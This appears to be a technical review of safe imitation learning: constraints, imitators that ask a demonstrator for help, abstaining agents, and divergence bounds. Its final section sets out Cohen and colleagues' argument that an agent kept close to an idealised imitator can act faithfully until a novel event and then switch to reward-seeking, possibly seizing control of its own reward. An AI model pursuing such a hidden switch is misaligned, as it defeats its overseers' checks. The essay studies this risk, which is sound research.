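Papadopoulos and Vouros tested the method on a maze game in which the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole while keeping it out of a marked circle and above a line. The learner trained on 40 demonstrated games without being given either limit, and broke the limits an average of 0.09 times per game. A learner that ignored the limits broke them 1.99 times per game, and one that inferred a cost function broke them 1.54 times. Adjusting the multiplier during training worked better than fixing it, the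 opposite of the racing result. On a board with nine limits, the learner averaged 1.7 violations per game, so the method reduces violations but does not rule them out. They leave hard constraints to future work.

Seo and colleagues use two sets of demonstrations, one fast but sometimes unsafe and the other safe but often slow. Their imitator stays as close as possible to the fast demonstrator while using only actions that the safe one also takes in the same situation. Formally, with $d_\pi$, $d_P$ and $d_S$ as the distributions over situation-action pairs for the imitator, the fast demonstrator and the safe one, they solve

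$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(d_\pi,d_P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{supp}(d_\pi)\subseteq\mathrm{supp}(d_S),$$

where the support, $\mathrm{supp}(d)$, is the set of pairs with probability above zero. The Lagrange multiplier again gives an exponential solution, in which pairs inside the safe support gain a factor of $e^\lambda$ relative to the rest. To estimate the support, they train a classifier to distinguish safe demonstrations from a larger unlabelled collection, and set its threshold so that it rejects about 1% of the safe pairs.

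On 38 simulated tasks, the method kept within the cost limit on 31. A comparison method that penalised divergence from the safe demonstrator did so on 32, but usually performed the tasks less well because it copied the demonstrator's slowness as well as her caution. Seo and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal past two obstacles, using 10 fast and 10 careful runs by a human operator and 94 unlabelled ones. The robot succeeded in all 10 trials without coming too close to an obstacle, and took 17 seconds on average. A policy cloned from the careful runs took 36 seconds, succeeded in 8 trials, and was too close to an obstacle 4% of the time.

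Under assumptions about the classifier and the data, the ideal policy provably has a high probability of never entering the unsafe region. The proof does not cover the trained policy, which samples actions from a bell curve and so gives every action some probability. Moving each action into the estimated support before the robot executes it reduces this mismatch but cannot always remove it.

A constraint on support also limits which acts the imitator may perform, but not how often it performs them. Suppose the careful driver from the crossings provides the safe demonstrations, and the fast driver never stops. The careful driver drove blind twice, so driving blind is in her support, and the imitator may copy the fast driver and do it every time. The threshold might exclude those two records as untypical of safe driving. But then the two drivers would have no permitted action in common at a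 blocked crossing, and unless the car could avoid such crossings, the problem would have no solution with a finite divergence.

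## The case for letting the imitator abstain or ask

An imitator that cannot predict what its demonstrator would do can abstain instead of guessing, either by stopping or by handing over the decision. If the driver sits beside the imitator and decides for it at every hedge where it is uncertain, her caution returns at those crossings, and the designers do not have to choose a weight, a penalty or a floor.

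### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The algorithm in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, makes asking part of the imitator's policy. The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each is a complete policy $\pi$ with a prior weight $w(\pi)$, and the weights sum to 1. Whenever the demonstrator makes a decision, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to her choice, then rescales the weights. The imitator's own actions do not change the weights, because they are not evidence about her.

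At each decision, the imitator ranks the models by their current weights and keeps those it should take seriously. After a history $h$, the model ranked $n$ stays in this top set if

$$w(\pi_n\mid h)\ge\alpha\sum_{m\le n}w(\pi_m\mid h),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designers choose. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models. The imitator then takes each action unaided with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it:

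$$\pi_i(a,\text{unaided}\mid h)=\min_{\pi'\in\text{top set}}\pi'(a\mid h).$$

These minimum probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the query probability, the chance that the demonstrator decides:

$$\theta(h)=1-\sum_a\min_{\pi'\in\text{top set}}\pi'(a\mid h).$$

If the models in the top set agree, $\theta$ is zero and the imitator acts without asking the demonstrator. If any of them gives an action zero probability, the imitator takes that action only if the demonstrator chooses it.

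*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) introduced the idea of trusting the most pessimistic of several plausible models, and applied it to a reinforcement learner. The agent picks the policy whose worst case across its most probable models of the world is best, and sometimes defers to a mentor. If it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an event that has not happened before.

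### Two models at a blocked crossing

Suppose the imitator's top set contains two models of the driver. The accurate one assigns probability 0.9 to stopping at a blocked crossing, and the other assigns it probability 0.

| At a blocked crossing | Stop | Drive through |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Model that never stops | 0 | 1.00 |
| Imitator acts unaided | 0 | 0.10 |
| Imitator asks and the driver decides | 0.81 | 0.09 |
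| Total with the imitator in charge | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The imitator asks with probability 0.9, yet the car drives blind almost twice as often as it would if the driver were in charge throughout. The imitator already drives through unaided at her full rate of 0.10. When it asks, she decides afresh and drives through a tenth of the time, which adds another 0.09. The car would match her rate exactly only if she stopped every time the imitator asked, but the imitator lacks that information.

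The distortion has a limit. As long as the accurate model is in the top set, the imitator's unaided probability for any action is at most the demonstrator's, and asking adds $\theta$ times hers. Therefore

$$\pi_i(a\mid h)\le(1+\theta(h))\,\pi_d(a\mid h).$$

Here the factor is 1.9. It cannot exceed 2 for a single decision, and it falls towards 1 as the models come to agree. In this example that usually happens at the first or second blocked crossing, because a single stop by the driver proves the other model is wrong.

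The method can also fail permanently. Suppose the two models start with equal weights and $\alpha$ is 0.01. There is a 1% chance that the driver goes straight through the first two times the imitator asks. If so, the careless model becomes 100 times as probable as the accurate one, whose weight falls just below 1%, and the accurate model leaves the top set. The imitator then drives through every blocked crossing and never asks about one again, so it cannot discover its mistake. With $\alpha=0.0001$, this failure would take four drive-throughs in a row, a one in 10,000 chance.

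### The theorems

Cohen and colleagues prove that such failures are rare if $\alpha$ is small enough. Let $w_d$ be the accurate model's prior weight. The probability that this model stays in the top set forever is at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w_d}.$$

In the example with $\alpha=0.01$, this gives 98%, and the true figure is 99%.

An imitator that always asked would resemble the demonstrator perfectly, so the other guarantees would mean little without a limit on asking. The theorem on limited querying provides one:

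$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right]\le s,\qquad s=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w_d}+12\right),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the query probability at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. Since the sum is finite, $\theta_t$ must shrink towards zero. The total number of queries can still be infinite. If $\theta_t$ fell as $1/\sqrt t$, for example, the cubes would have a finite sum but the imitator would go on asking forever, more and more rarely.

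The next theorem bounds the divergence between whole histories. It assumes that the accurate model stays in the top set, and that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who made earlier decisions. Over $t$ steps,

$$\mathrm{KL}_t(P_i,P_d)\le\frac{s^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/w_d)^2}-\ln\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{w_d}\right).$$

The bound grows more slowly than $t$, so the average reverse divergence per step tends to zero. Reverse divergence penalises omissions only lightly, but a companion theorem shows that the imitator's unaided action probabilities also converge to the demonstrator's, so the imitator should eventually perform an act that it omits at first.

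The theorem on preserving unlikeliness covers single events. Suppose a bad event has probability $p$ over $t$ steps with the demonstrator in charge, and let $k=t^2s$. With the imitator in charge, the probability that the event happens while the accurate model stays in the top set is at most

$$\frac{k}{\left(\ln\frac{k}{27p}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\tfrac13(k/p)^{1/3}\right)\right)^3}.$$

This bound is polylogarithmic in $1/p$, so it falls very slowly as $p$ shrinks. In the two-model example with $\alpha=0.01$, $s$ is 120 million, and even for a single crossing the bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, unless $p$ is below about $10^{-214}$. At $p=10^{-10{,}000}$, halving the bound requires reducing $p$ to about $10^{-12{,}600}$.

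The weakness comes from the theorem limiting the imitator's asking only on average. Along any one history, the probability ratio is at most the product of the factors $1+\theta$, which is small if the imitator soon stops asking. But a rare event may consist of exactly those histories in which the imitator kept asking far longer than usual.

The imitator can do much better than the bounds guarantee. In the two-model example, it asks about blocked crossings 1.1 times on average before it settles on one model, whereas the theorem would allow it to ask with certainty at 120 million of them.

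Cohen and colleagues also ran a small simulation, in which the demonstrator handles restaurant requests from a travel agency's three fussy clients. For each request she specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant must have a Michelin star. She says yes to each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, which gives $3^{12}$ (531,441) possible models of her. A client quits once the recommendations become over 100 times more probable under some other set of preferences than under the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after a single restaurant without one.

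The simulation used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ and ran for 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which included a request. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked an average of about 487 times per run, or about once in 25 requests, and no client quit. This is encouraging for rare protective acts, since some of the clients would not forgive a single omission. However, the set of models contained the true demonstrator by design. With equal prior weights, $s$ would be about $2\times10^{50}$, so the theorems do not explain the result.

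### What the guarantee requires

The theorems hold only if the true demonstrator is among the candidate models. If the driver slows on hearing a lorry, models that use only camera images may all predict driving through, in which case the imitator will not ask. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that a good approximation of the demonstrator would be enough if it also rarely causes the bad event, but they have not proved this.

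They advise setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w_d$, but the designers do not know $w_d$, and they offer no general method for estimating it. Training first on recorded demonstrations helps, because it raises the accurate model's weight. If half the models confidently predict one action and half another, one observation nearly doubles the accurate model's weight. Training helps less with rare acts, because models that differ from the driver only at hedges keep their relative weights until a hedge appears, however many clear crossings the record contains.

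The calculation is also intractable in general, because the theory allows every computer program of a certain kind to be a candidate, and nobody can update weights on that many. Cohen and Hutter acknowledged the same problem for their pessimistic agent in 2020.

The demonstrator may behave differently when answering questions than when driving. A driver who looks up from her phone to answer may be less careful than one who has been watching the road for ten minutes. The theorems on whole histories and single events would not cover that difference.

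### Avoiding catastrophe without a list of models

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, look for a guarantee that does not depend on Bayesian inference. At each step, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Its payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, at that step. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. They want regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks at a shrinking share of steps.

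Instead of weighing models, the agent relies on similarity between situations. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ for input $x$, and $\pi_m$ is the mentor's policy, they assume that some number $L$ satisfies

$$|\mu(x,\pi_m(x))-\mu(x,\pi_m(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

They call this local generalisation: what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

This assumption alone is not enough. In the worst case, any agent that asks at a vanishing share of steps provably has regret approaching 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections and chooses the safe action in each at random, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. Each wrong guess adds little risk, but the agent makes many of them. With $L=1$, 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000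 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action has, on average, a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent's chance of surviving is then at most about one in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite Littlestone dimension is sufficient, because it limits how many mistakes a good learner makes even when an adversary chooses the inputs. A finite VC dimension, which limits how many situations the class can label in every possible way, is also sufficient if the inputs are random enough not to be concentrated on a few points.

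The algorithm keeps weights on a manageable set of policies and queries the mentor at random moments to update those weights. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is far from every input on which the mentor has chosen the proposed action. The updates limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and querying on unfamiliar inputs limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

For inputs described by $n$ numbers, regret falls roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent whose input is a single number asks at about 10% of a million steps. With ten numbers it asks at about 72%, and a camera image contains far more than ten numbers.

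This result protects against catastrophe but does not guarantee that the agent will act like the mentor. The agent may depart from the mentor wherever local generalisation makes doing so nearly harmless. Whether local generalisation does this for protective acts depends on how the system represents its inputs. For example, a plastic bag and a small child can look alike from a distance but require very different responses.

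The 2024 work measures regret by comparing the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, which misses any harm from the agent steering itself into worse situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, even when some errors are permanent. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average shortfall per step and how often it asks for help both approach zero.

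### Deciding when to ask in practice

Working systems replace the list of models with methods that need less computation. Cohen and colleagues summarise three earlier designs. EnsembleDAgger, by Menda and colleagues (2019), trains several imitators and defers to the demonstrator when the imitators disagree enough. Zhang and Cho (2017) train a separate predictor of the imitator's error and ask the demonstrator for help when the predicted error passes a threshold. Hoque and colleagues (2021) added a second, lower threshold at which the imitator stops asking, so the demonstrator handles a few long stretches instead of many short interruptions.

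An ensemble cannot detect a loss of caution that all its members share. Five cloned policies that never stop will agree at every hedge, so they will never ask for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) also criticises triggers based on disagreement, and proposes one that learns from when human supervisors chose to intervene. An error predictor has a better chance of detecting the loss. If the record shows 18 stops at 20 blocked crossings and the clone drives through all 20, the predictor can learn that the clone is usually wrong there.

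In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) tested such a predictor on robot policies that choose actions from camera images and written instructions. The predictor estimates how far the policy's action is from the expert's, and if the estimate exceeds a threshold, the robot asks for help. To set the threshold, they ran the system on held-out tasks with many candidate values and discarded any value that led to too many failures to certify the target success rate. They then chose the remaining value that made the robot ask least often.

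The table gives average results for one of three policies on simulated robot-arm tasks. The random trigger asks at the same rate as the learned predictor.

| What triggers a question | Tasks completed | Decisions handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.8% | 0% |
| Chance | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| Unfamiliar camera image | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| Policy spreads probability over many actions | 70.2% | 59.1% |
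| Learned error predictor | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The robot's success depended more on when it asked for help than on how often. Random questions raised the success rate by less than 3 percentage points, while the same number of well-chosen ones raised it by more than 9. Adding the expert's answers to the robot's stored examples later raised success further and reduced how often it asked. But the expert was another trained policy, and a person might tire of answering questions about half of all decisions.

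The calibration method is better suited to frequent failures than to rare ones. Liu and colleagues set success targets for this policy of 80% on three groups of tasks and 40% on the hardest. The same kind of test would need about 150,000 collision-free trial crossings to certify with 95% confidence that an imitator collides less than once in 50,000 crossings, even with only one candidate threshold.

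*INSIGHT* (2025) uses the probabilities that a similar policy assigns to each piece of its output to trigger requests for help. Dense human labels of when help was needed gave the most reliable trigger, and weaker labels were a practical alternative.

### Giving a system the option to stop

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by operating software, often act when they should not. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks with incomplete instructions, giving them the option to quit. In one task, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. In the paper's illustration, an ordinary agent sends the money to the first address. An agent that is only permitted to quit notices the ambiguity but sends the money anyway. An agent told to quit when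 it cannot rule out harm stops and asks which address to use.

Permission alone raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the explicit instructions raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. GPT-5 quit only 12%, and its score rose from 1.78 to 2.11. The smallest Llama model never quit and became slightly less safe.

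The small loss of helpfulness is less impressive than it looks, because most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with. Quitting was also often right in these tasks, so the experiment could not measure how often the instructions would make an agent quit ordinary work. A language model also simulated the software and awarded both scores.

For robots, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) defines abstention as declining to carry out an instruction that is ambiguous, impossible or unrelated to the scene. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on only 43% of the questions where it should have, well below the human rate. Models did better when the necessary visual information was missing than when the question was ambiguous or depended on someone's preferences.

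### Asking someone and stopping alone

Some systems can ask for help during training but can only abstain afterwards. In *SAFARI* (Di Palo and Johns, 2020), a robot attempts a task during training and halts when its situation becomes too unfamiliar, so that a human can demonstrate what to do. A real robot arm trained on 50 demonstrations completed 15 of 25 test tasks when it had requested none of the demonstrations, and 20 when it had requested 40 of them. After training, the robot still halts when its uncertainty passes a threshold, but nobody takes over.

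When the imitator asks, the demonstrator picks the action from her own policy, so the history still resembles one she might have produced herself. When the imitator stops with nobody there to ask, it takes an action the designers chose. The demonstrator might never take that action in that situation, in which case the probability ratio is infinite and the theorems of Cohen and colleagues do not apply.

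In the two-model example, a car that stops whenever it would have asked matches the driver exactly, stopping at 90% of blocked crossings and driving through 10%. It does so only because stopping happens to be what she usually does there. Now suppose the car is halfway across a junction when an ambulance approaches. One model predicts that she would accelerate clear and the other that she would pull aside. The minimum probability of each action across the two models is zero, so the imitator is certain to abstain. The driver picks one of the two actions if she is present, but if she is absent, the car stops in the ambulance's path, which she has never done.

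If the car only stops, the imitator also gets no new evidence. The two models keep their weights, so the car will abstain again next time. It may get stuck where it stopped, as a car with a safety layer can. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) argues that a robot should not always stop when it is uncertain. When the instruction is ambiguous, its robot asks the user to clarify. When none of the actions it can generate would complete the task, it requests further training.

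Asking takes time, as well as a person to answer. The theory assumes that the demonstrator's answer arrives before the next step, but a simulated car may take ten steps a second, and a remote supervisor needs several seconds to understand a scene. Until she answers, the car has to act, and its designers again decide how. Di Palo and Johns reduce this problem by predicting several steps ahead and measuring how unfamiliar the predicted situations are. In their tests, this revealed coming failures in fewer steps with about the same accuracy. A car that did the same could ask about the hedge while still approaching it.

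## First dispute: how much of the fidelity guarantee survives each change

Designers who change the distribution an imitator learns lose the proof that it behaves as the demonstrator does. If they know the demonstrator's policy exactly, part of the guarantee survives, because each remedy changes her probabilities by a factor they can calculate. Usually they know her policy only through an imitator, and then supporters of pure imitation have a much stronger case that nothing of the guarantee remains.

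### Bounds relative to a known demonstrator

The four bounds in this part come from short derivations made here, not from published theorems. Let $\pi'$ be the changed policy and $P'$ the distribution over whole histories that it produces. A history's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its factors cancel in the probability ratio:

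$$\frac{P'(h)}{P_d(h)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi'(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_d(a_t\mid h_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is everything that happened before action $a_t$. If this ratio is at most $R$ for every history in which a bad event $B$ happens, then $P'(B)\le R\,P_d(B)$. The table gives $R$ for each remedy.

| Change to the demonstrator's policy | Largest factor $R$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action weights between 1 and $W$ | $W^k$, with $k$ the most upweighted acts on any path | $W=10$, $k=3$: 1,000 |
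| Penalty $C(h)\ge 0$ on whole histories | $1/\mathbb{E}_d[e^{-C/\beta}]$ | 2 per blind drive-through, $\beta=1$, 1,000 crossings: 5.6 |
| Mask on actions with total probability at most $\delta$ per step | $(1-\delta)^{-T}$ | $\delta=0.001$, $T=1{,}000$: 2.72 |
| Asking with probability $\theta_t$ at step $t$ | Largest product of $(1+\theta_t)$ on any path | One decision with $\theta=0.9$: 1.9 |

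The bound for weights holds because the weighted policy is $\pi_d$ multiplied by $w(s,a)$ and divided by $Z(s)$. If no weight is below 1, $Z(s)$ is at least 1, so the probability of an upweighted act rises by at most a factor of $W$ and the probability of any other act does not rise. This covers any positive weights, because dividing all the weights in a situation by the smallest one leaves the policy unchanged.

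Real histories can come close to the limit of 1,000. With a weight of 10 on stops, the imitator stops at a clear crossing 9.6 times as often as the driver. She stops at three clear crossings in a row about once in 7.5 million attempts, and the imitator does so about once in 8,600, or 874 times as often. If those three stops caused a pile-up behind the car, the weight would make the pile-up 874 times as likely. Over 1,000 crossings she stops about 23 times, so the limit rises to about $10^{23}$, which is too large to guarantee anything.

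The bound for penalties comes from the exponential solution that Korbak and colleagues derived for whole sequences of text, $P'(h)=P_d(h)\,e^{-C(h)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the demonstrator's average of $e^{-C/\beta}$. The exponential is never above 1, so no history's probability rises by more than a factor of $1/Z$. This factor is at most $e^{\mathbb{E}_d[C]/\beta}$, so a penalty that the demonstrator seldom incurs changes little else. The probability of events that incur no penalty rises by exactly $1/Z$, so a penalty that omits some danger makes that danger slightly more likely. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves more generally that when a language model is trained on automatically checked answers, two outcomes with the same reward keep their relative probabilities.

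Random environments complicate this bound. When a language model writes text, nothing random happens between one word and the next. On the road, the exponential formula would also change how often the car meets a hedge. In the crossing example, it would reduce blocked crossings from 2% of the total to 1.83%, because penalties occur there. A car on a fixed route can change only its own behaviour, so its best policy is instead to stop at a blocked crossing 1.095 times as often as the driver, however many such crossings it meets. On a stretch of 1,000 crossings with 40 blocked views instead of the usual 20, the car is 37 times as likely as the driver to stop at all 40, well above the factor of 5.6.

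Let $V$ be the best score the policy can expect from a situation onwards, counting both penalties and the divergence term. Whenever chance produces a situation with a lower $V$ than expected, the history's ratio is multiplied by $e^{(\text{expected }V-\text{actual }V)/\beta}$, which loosens the guarantee. For penalties that depend only on the current action, designers can account for this with a bound that multiplies $1/Z(s)$ over the situations the car actually meets.

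If a mask removes at most $\delta$ of the probability at each step, rescaling divides each permitted action's probability by at least $1-\delta$. Over $T$ steps, this raises the probability of a permitted sequence by a factor of at most $(1-\delta)^{-T}$. With $\delta=0.001$, that bound grows from 2.72 at 1,000 steps to about 22,000 at 10,000 steps. A mask that forbids driving blind removes 10% of the driver's probability at blocked crossings and nothing elsewhere, so only blocked crossings increase the factor, and 20 of them raise it to 8.2.

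A safety layer that replaces forbidden actions with a substitute has a weaker guarantee, because the ratio is infinite if the demonstrator never takes the substitute action in that situation. The two histories still agree until the demonstrator would first have taken a forbidden action, so the probability of any event rises by at most $1-(1-\delta)^T$. With the same $\delta$ and 1,000 steps, this bound is 0.63, which is too loose to protect against a rare disaster.

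The factor for asking follows from the way Cohen and colleagues defined their imitator in 2022, and it holds only while the true model stays in the top set. Designers have to add the chance that it drops out, so

$$P'(B)\le R\,P_d(B)+\frac{\alpha}{w_d}.$$

In the two-model example with $\alpha=0.01$, the added term is 0.02, a thousand times the driver's collision rate per crossing. The designers would have to lower $\alpha$ to 0.00001 to match her rate, and the imitator might then ask more often.

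The imitator could also limit $R$ directly by keeping a running total of its query probabilities and handing every later decision to the demonstrator before the total exceeds a cap $\Theta$. Since $1+\theta\le e^\theta$, $R$ is then at most $e^\Theta$, or about 20 for a cap of 3. This keeps a rare event's probability roughly in proportion to the demonstrator's, whereas the bound published in 2022 shrinks only polylogarithmically. However, an imitator that stays uncertain for too long can no longer act independently.

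These factors multiply over a history, so they are of little use for assessing a long deployment as a whole, but they can still be useful for assessing a collision at one crossing. If earlier actions do not affect that crossing, only the ratio there matters. A mask, a floor of 0.99 and a penalty of 2 each raise the probability of stopping at a blocked crossing by about a tenth and lower the probability of driving blind.

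### Average measures and the direction of a change

A designer without such formulas might compare policies by how closely they resemble the driver on average. The table does so for four versions of the car. KL(car, driver) is the reverse divergence and KL(driver, car) is the forward one, both in nats per crossing. The largest ratio is the greatest factor by which any single action became more likely in its situation. The driver has 20 collisions per million crossings.

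| Car | Total variation | KL(car, driver) | KL(driver, car) | Largest ratio | Collisions per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stops | 0.023 | 0.051 | infinite | 10 | 200 |
| Weight 10 on stops | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.035 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| Floor of 0.99 at blocked crossings | 0.0018 | 0.0014 | 0.0029 | 1.10 | 2 |
| Mask on driving blind | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | infinite | 1.11 | 0 |

Under both total variation and the reverse divergence, the over-cautious car with weighted stops counts as less faithful than the car that has lost all its caution, though the careless car collides about 90 times as often. The over-cautious car makes most of its changes at clear crossings, which account for 96% of its total variation distance and 98% of its reverse divergence. The careless car's most dangerous change affects only the 2% of crossings with a blocked view.

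The forward divergence ranks those two cars correctly because it penalises omissions heavily. But it also penalises omitting a bad habit. The masked car has no collisions, yet its forward divergence is infinite because it never drives blind, which the driver sometimes does.

These measures show how large a change is, but not which acts are dangerous. The largest ratio has the same limitation, since it is 10 for the careless car and 9.6 for the over-cautious one. A bound on a particular event requires someone to name the event, but it does distinguish the two cars. Driving blind at a blocked crossing becomes ten times as likely in the careless car and about a ninth as likely in the over-cautious one.

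Even without naming it, the stricter event-level requirement sorts these cars fairly well. A limit of $c=2$ on every event at a single crossing admits the cars with the floor and the mask and rejects the other two. The weighted car would pass too, with a largest ratio of 1.10, if its designers had weighted only the stops at blocked crossings.

Limiting an average measure such as KL divergence also limits the probability of a specific event, but only loosely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a small KL divergence from a reference policy limits the change in the probability of a bad act, and that the resulting probability is small only if the reference policy's is also small. The driver collides once in 50,000 crossings, and a reverse divergence of 0.051 nats per crossing would allow up to about one collision in 100 crossings. The careless car has exactly that divergence but collides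 once in 5,000 crossings, far less often than the bound allows.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains why a policy can make rare events much more likely while diverging little from the reference policy. Raising an outcome's probability from $q$ to a much larger but still small $\alpha$ adds about $\alpha\ln(\alpha/q)$ nats of divergence. Raising it from one in a billion to one in a thousand therefore adds about 0.013 nats, less than a fifth of the divergence of the car with weighted stops. If extreme rewards are frequent enough under the reference policy, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards with almost no divergence but are no more useful than the reference.

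Kwa and colleagues' proof for language models relies on there being no randomness between words. They found no clear sign of such extreme rewards in the two reward models they tested, and a bounded reward prevents the problem. The penalties considered here only subtract from the reward, so it cannot rise above zero and this particular failure does not arise. It could arise if designers also rewarded the car for progress without an upper limit.

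Another response is to choose a measure that is more sensitive to large ratios. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence, which is the probability ratio averaged under the new policy, minus 1. They apply it to the distribution of situations the policy reaches and actions it takes there, because action probabilities alone do not show where the policy ends up. For example, one wrong turn can put a car on a different road for the rest of its journey. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and language models, comparing the situations reached gave better results on the true objective than comparing action probabilities.

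Chi-squared also gives a tighter limit on rare events. The careless car scores 0.185, which rules out collisions more frequent than about once in 500 crossings, compared with once in 100 under the KL limit. But the over-cautious car scores 0.370, so chi-squared also ranks it as less faithful.

### Closeness to an imitator is not closeness to the demonstrator

Designers seldom know $\pi_d$, so they usually apply a weight, penalty or mask to an imitator $\pi_0$. The bounds then limit $P'(B)$ relative to the imitator's probability of $B$, and any error in the imitator gets multiplied. With a million recorded crossings, the guarantee of Foster and colleagues allowed an imitator to collide as often as once in 9,000 crossings, even though the driver collides once in 50,000. If another event is as rare as her collisions, an action weight of 10 on an act involved in it would raise the limit for that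 event from one in 9,000 to one in 900.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap between a policy and the demonstrator can be unlimited, even if the policy stays close to a good imitator, when designers measure closeness by KL divergence. Suppose the driver never turns round on a motorway, but her imitator does so with probability 0.001 because its data cannot rule out the turn. A third policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, and KL(driver, imitator) is only 0.001 nats. Yet KL(third policy, driver) is infinite, because the third policy sometimes makes a turn that the driver never makes.

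The problem comes from the directions of the divergences. Training by likelihood keeps KL(demonstrator, imitator) small, which trains the imitator to give reasonable probability to everything the demonstrator does but puts much less pressure on it to give tiny probabilities to everything she avoids. A KL penalty then keeps the trained agent close to an imitator that may give more than a tiny probability to acts she would never perform.

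An imitator's small errors matter more once the objective includes a reward. If a plain imitator mistakenly gives an action a probability of one in a thousand, it takes that action about once in a thousand chances. Training an agent to maximise reward makes the mistaken actions that earn the most reward more likely. An error that is tolerable in an unmodified imitator can therefore be dangerous when that imitator serves as the reference for reinforcement learning.

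### Novel situations

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised imitator whose possible models of the demonstrator are all the computable policies. It assigns a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$ to a model whose shortest program has $\ell$ bits, so simpler models start with more weight. It then updates these weights on what trusted humans did, and predicts with the weighted average of all the models.

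For any event that has never happened before and has a short description, such as the car's odometer reaching 100,000, each model of the driver has a counterpart that behaves identically until the event and then acts to maximise reward. The counterpart's code is $\Delta$ bits longer, which covers descriptions of the event, the reward and the target score, and a small fixed amount of code for the search. It therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original model's weight. Because the two make the same predictions until the event happens, no amount of earlier data changes their relative weight.

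When the event does happen, at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total belief predicts the switch. If $\pi^*$ is the reward-seeking policy and $\xi$ the imitator, then for any later sequence of actions

$$\xi(\text{actions})\ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(\text{actions}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\xi)\le\Delta\ln 2.$$

This limit covers the rest of the agent's life. If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, a permanent switch would use at most 69 nats in total, an average of 0.00007 nats per decision over a million decisions. The agent can imitate faithfully until a suitable event occurs, leaving the whole allowance for afterwards. The bound does not depend on how cautious the humans actually are.

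More data barely helps. It raises $\Delta$ by making the simplest events that have not yet happened more complicated to describe, but Cohen and colleagues show that this complexity eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy can stay within the allowance. Whether this leads to disaster depends on whether the agent is clever enough to find such a policy and whether near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the agent can secure it only by taking control of its own reward. The idealised imitator is also impossible to compute, but Cohen and colleagues treat it as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction, and argue that its failure is a reason for concern about real systems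 as they become more careful.

A reader of the LessWrong post by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues objected that an agent able to extrapolate past rewards to new situations can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. A reply pointed out that rewards may extrapolate further than behaviour, since people can recognise that curing malaria is good even if the cure involves steps they would never have taken themselves. The reply seems right for ambitious goals, where the agent is useful because it finds unfamiliar methods. The objection is stronger for behaviour like stopping at hedges, where the reward and the normal behaviour depend on the same features of the road.

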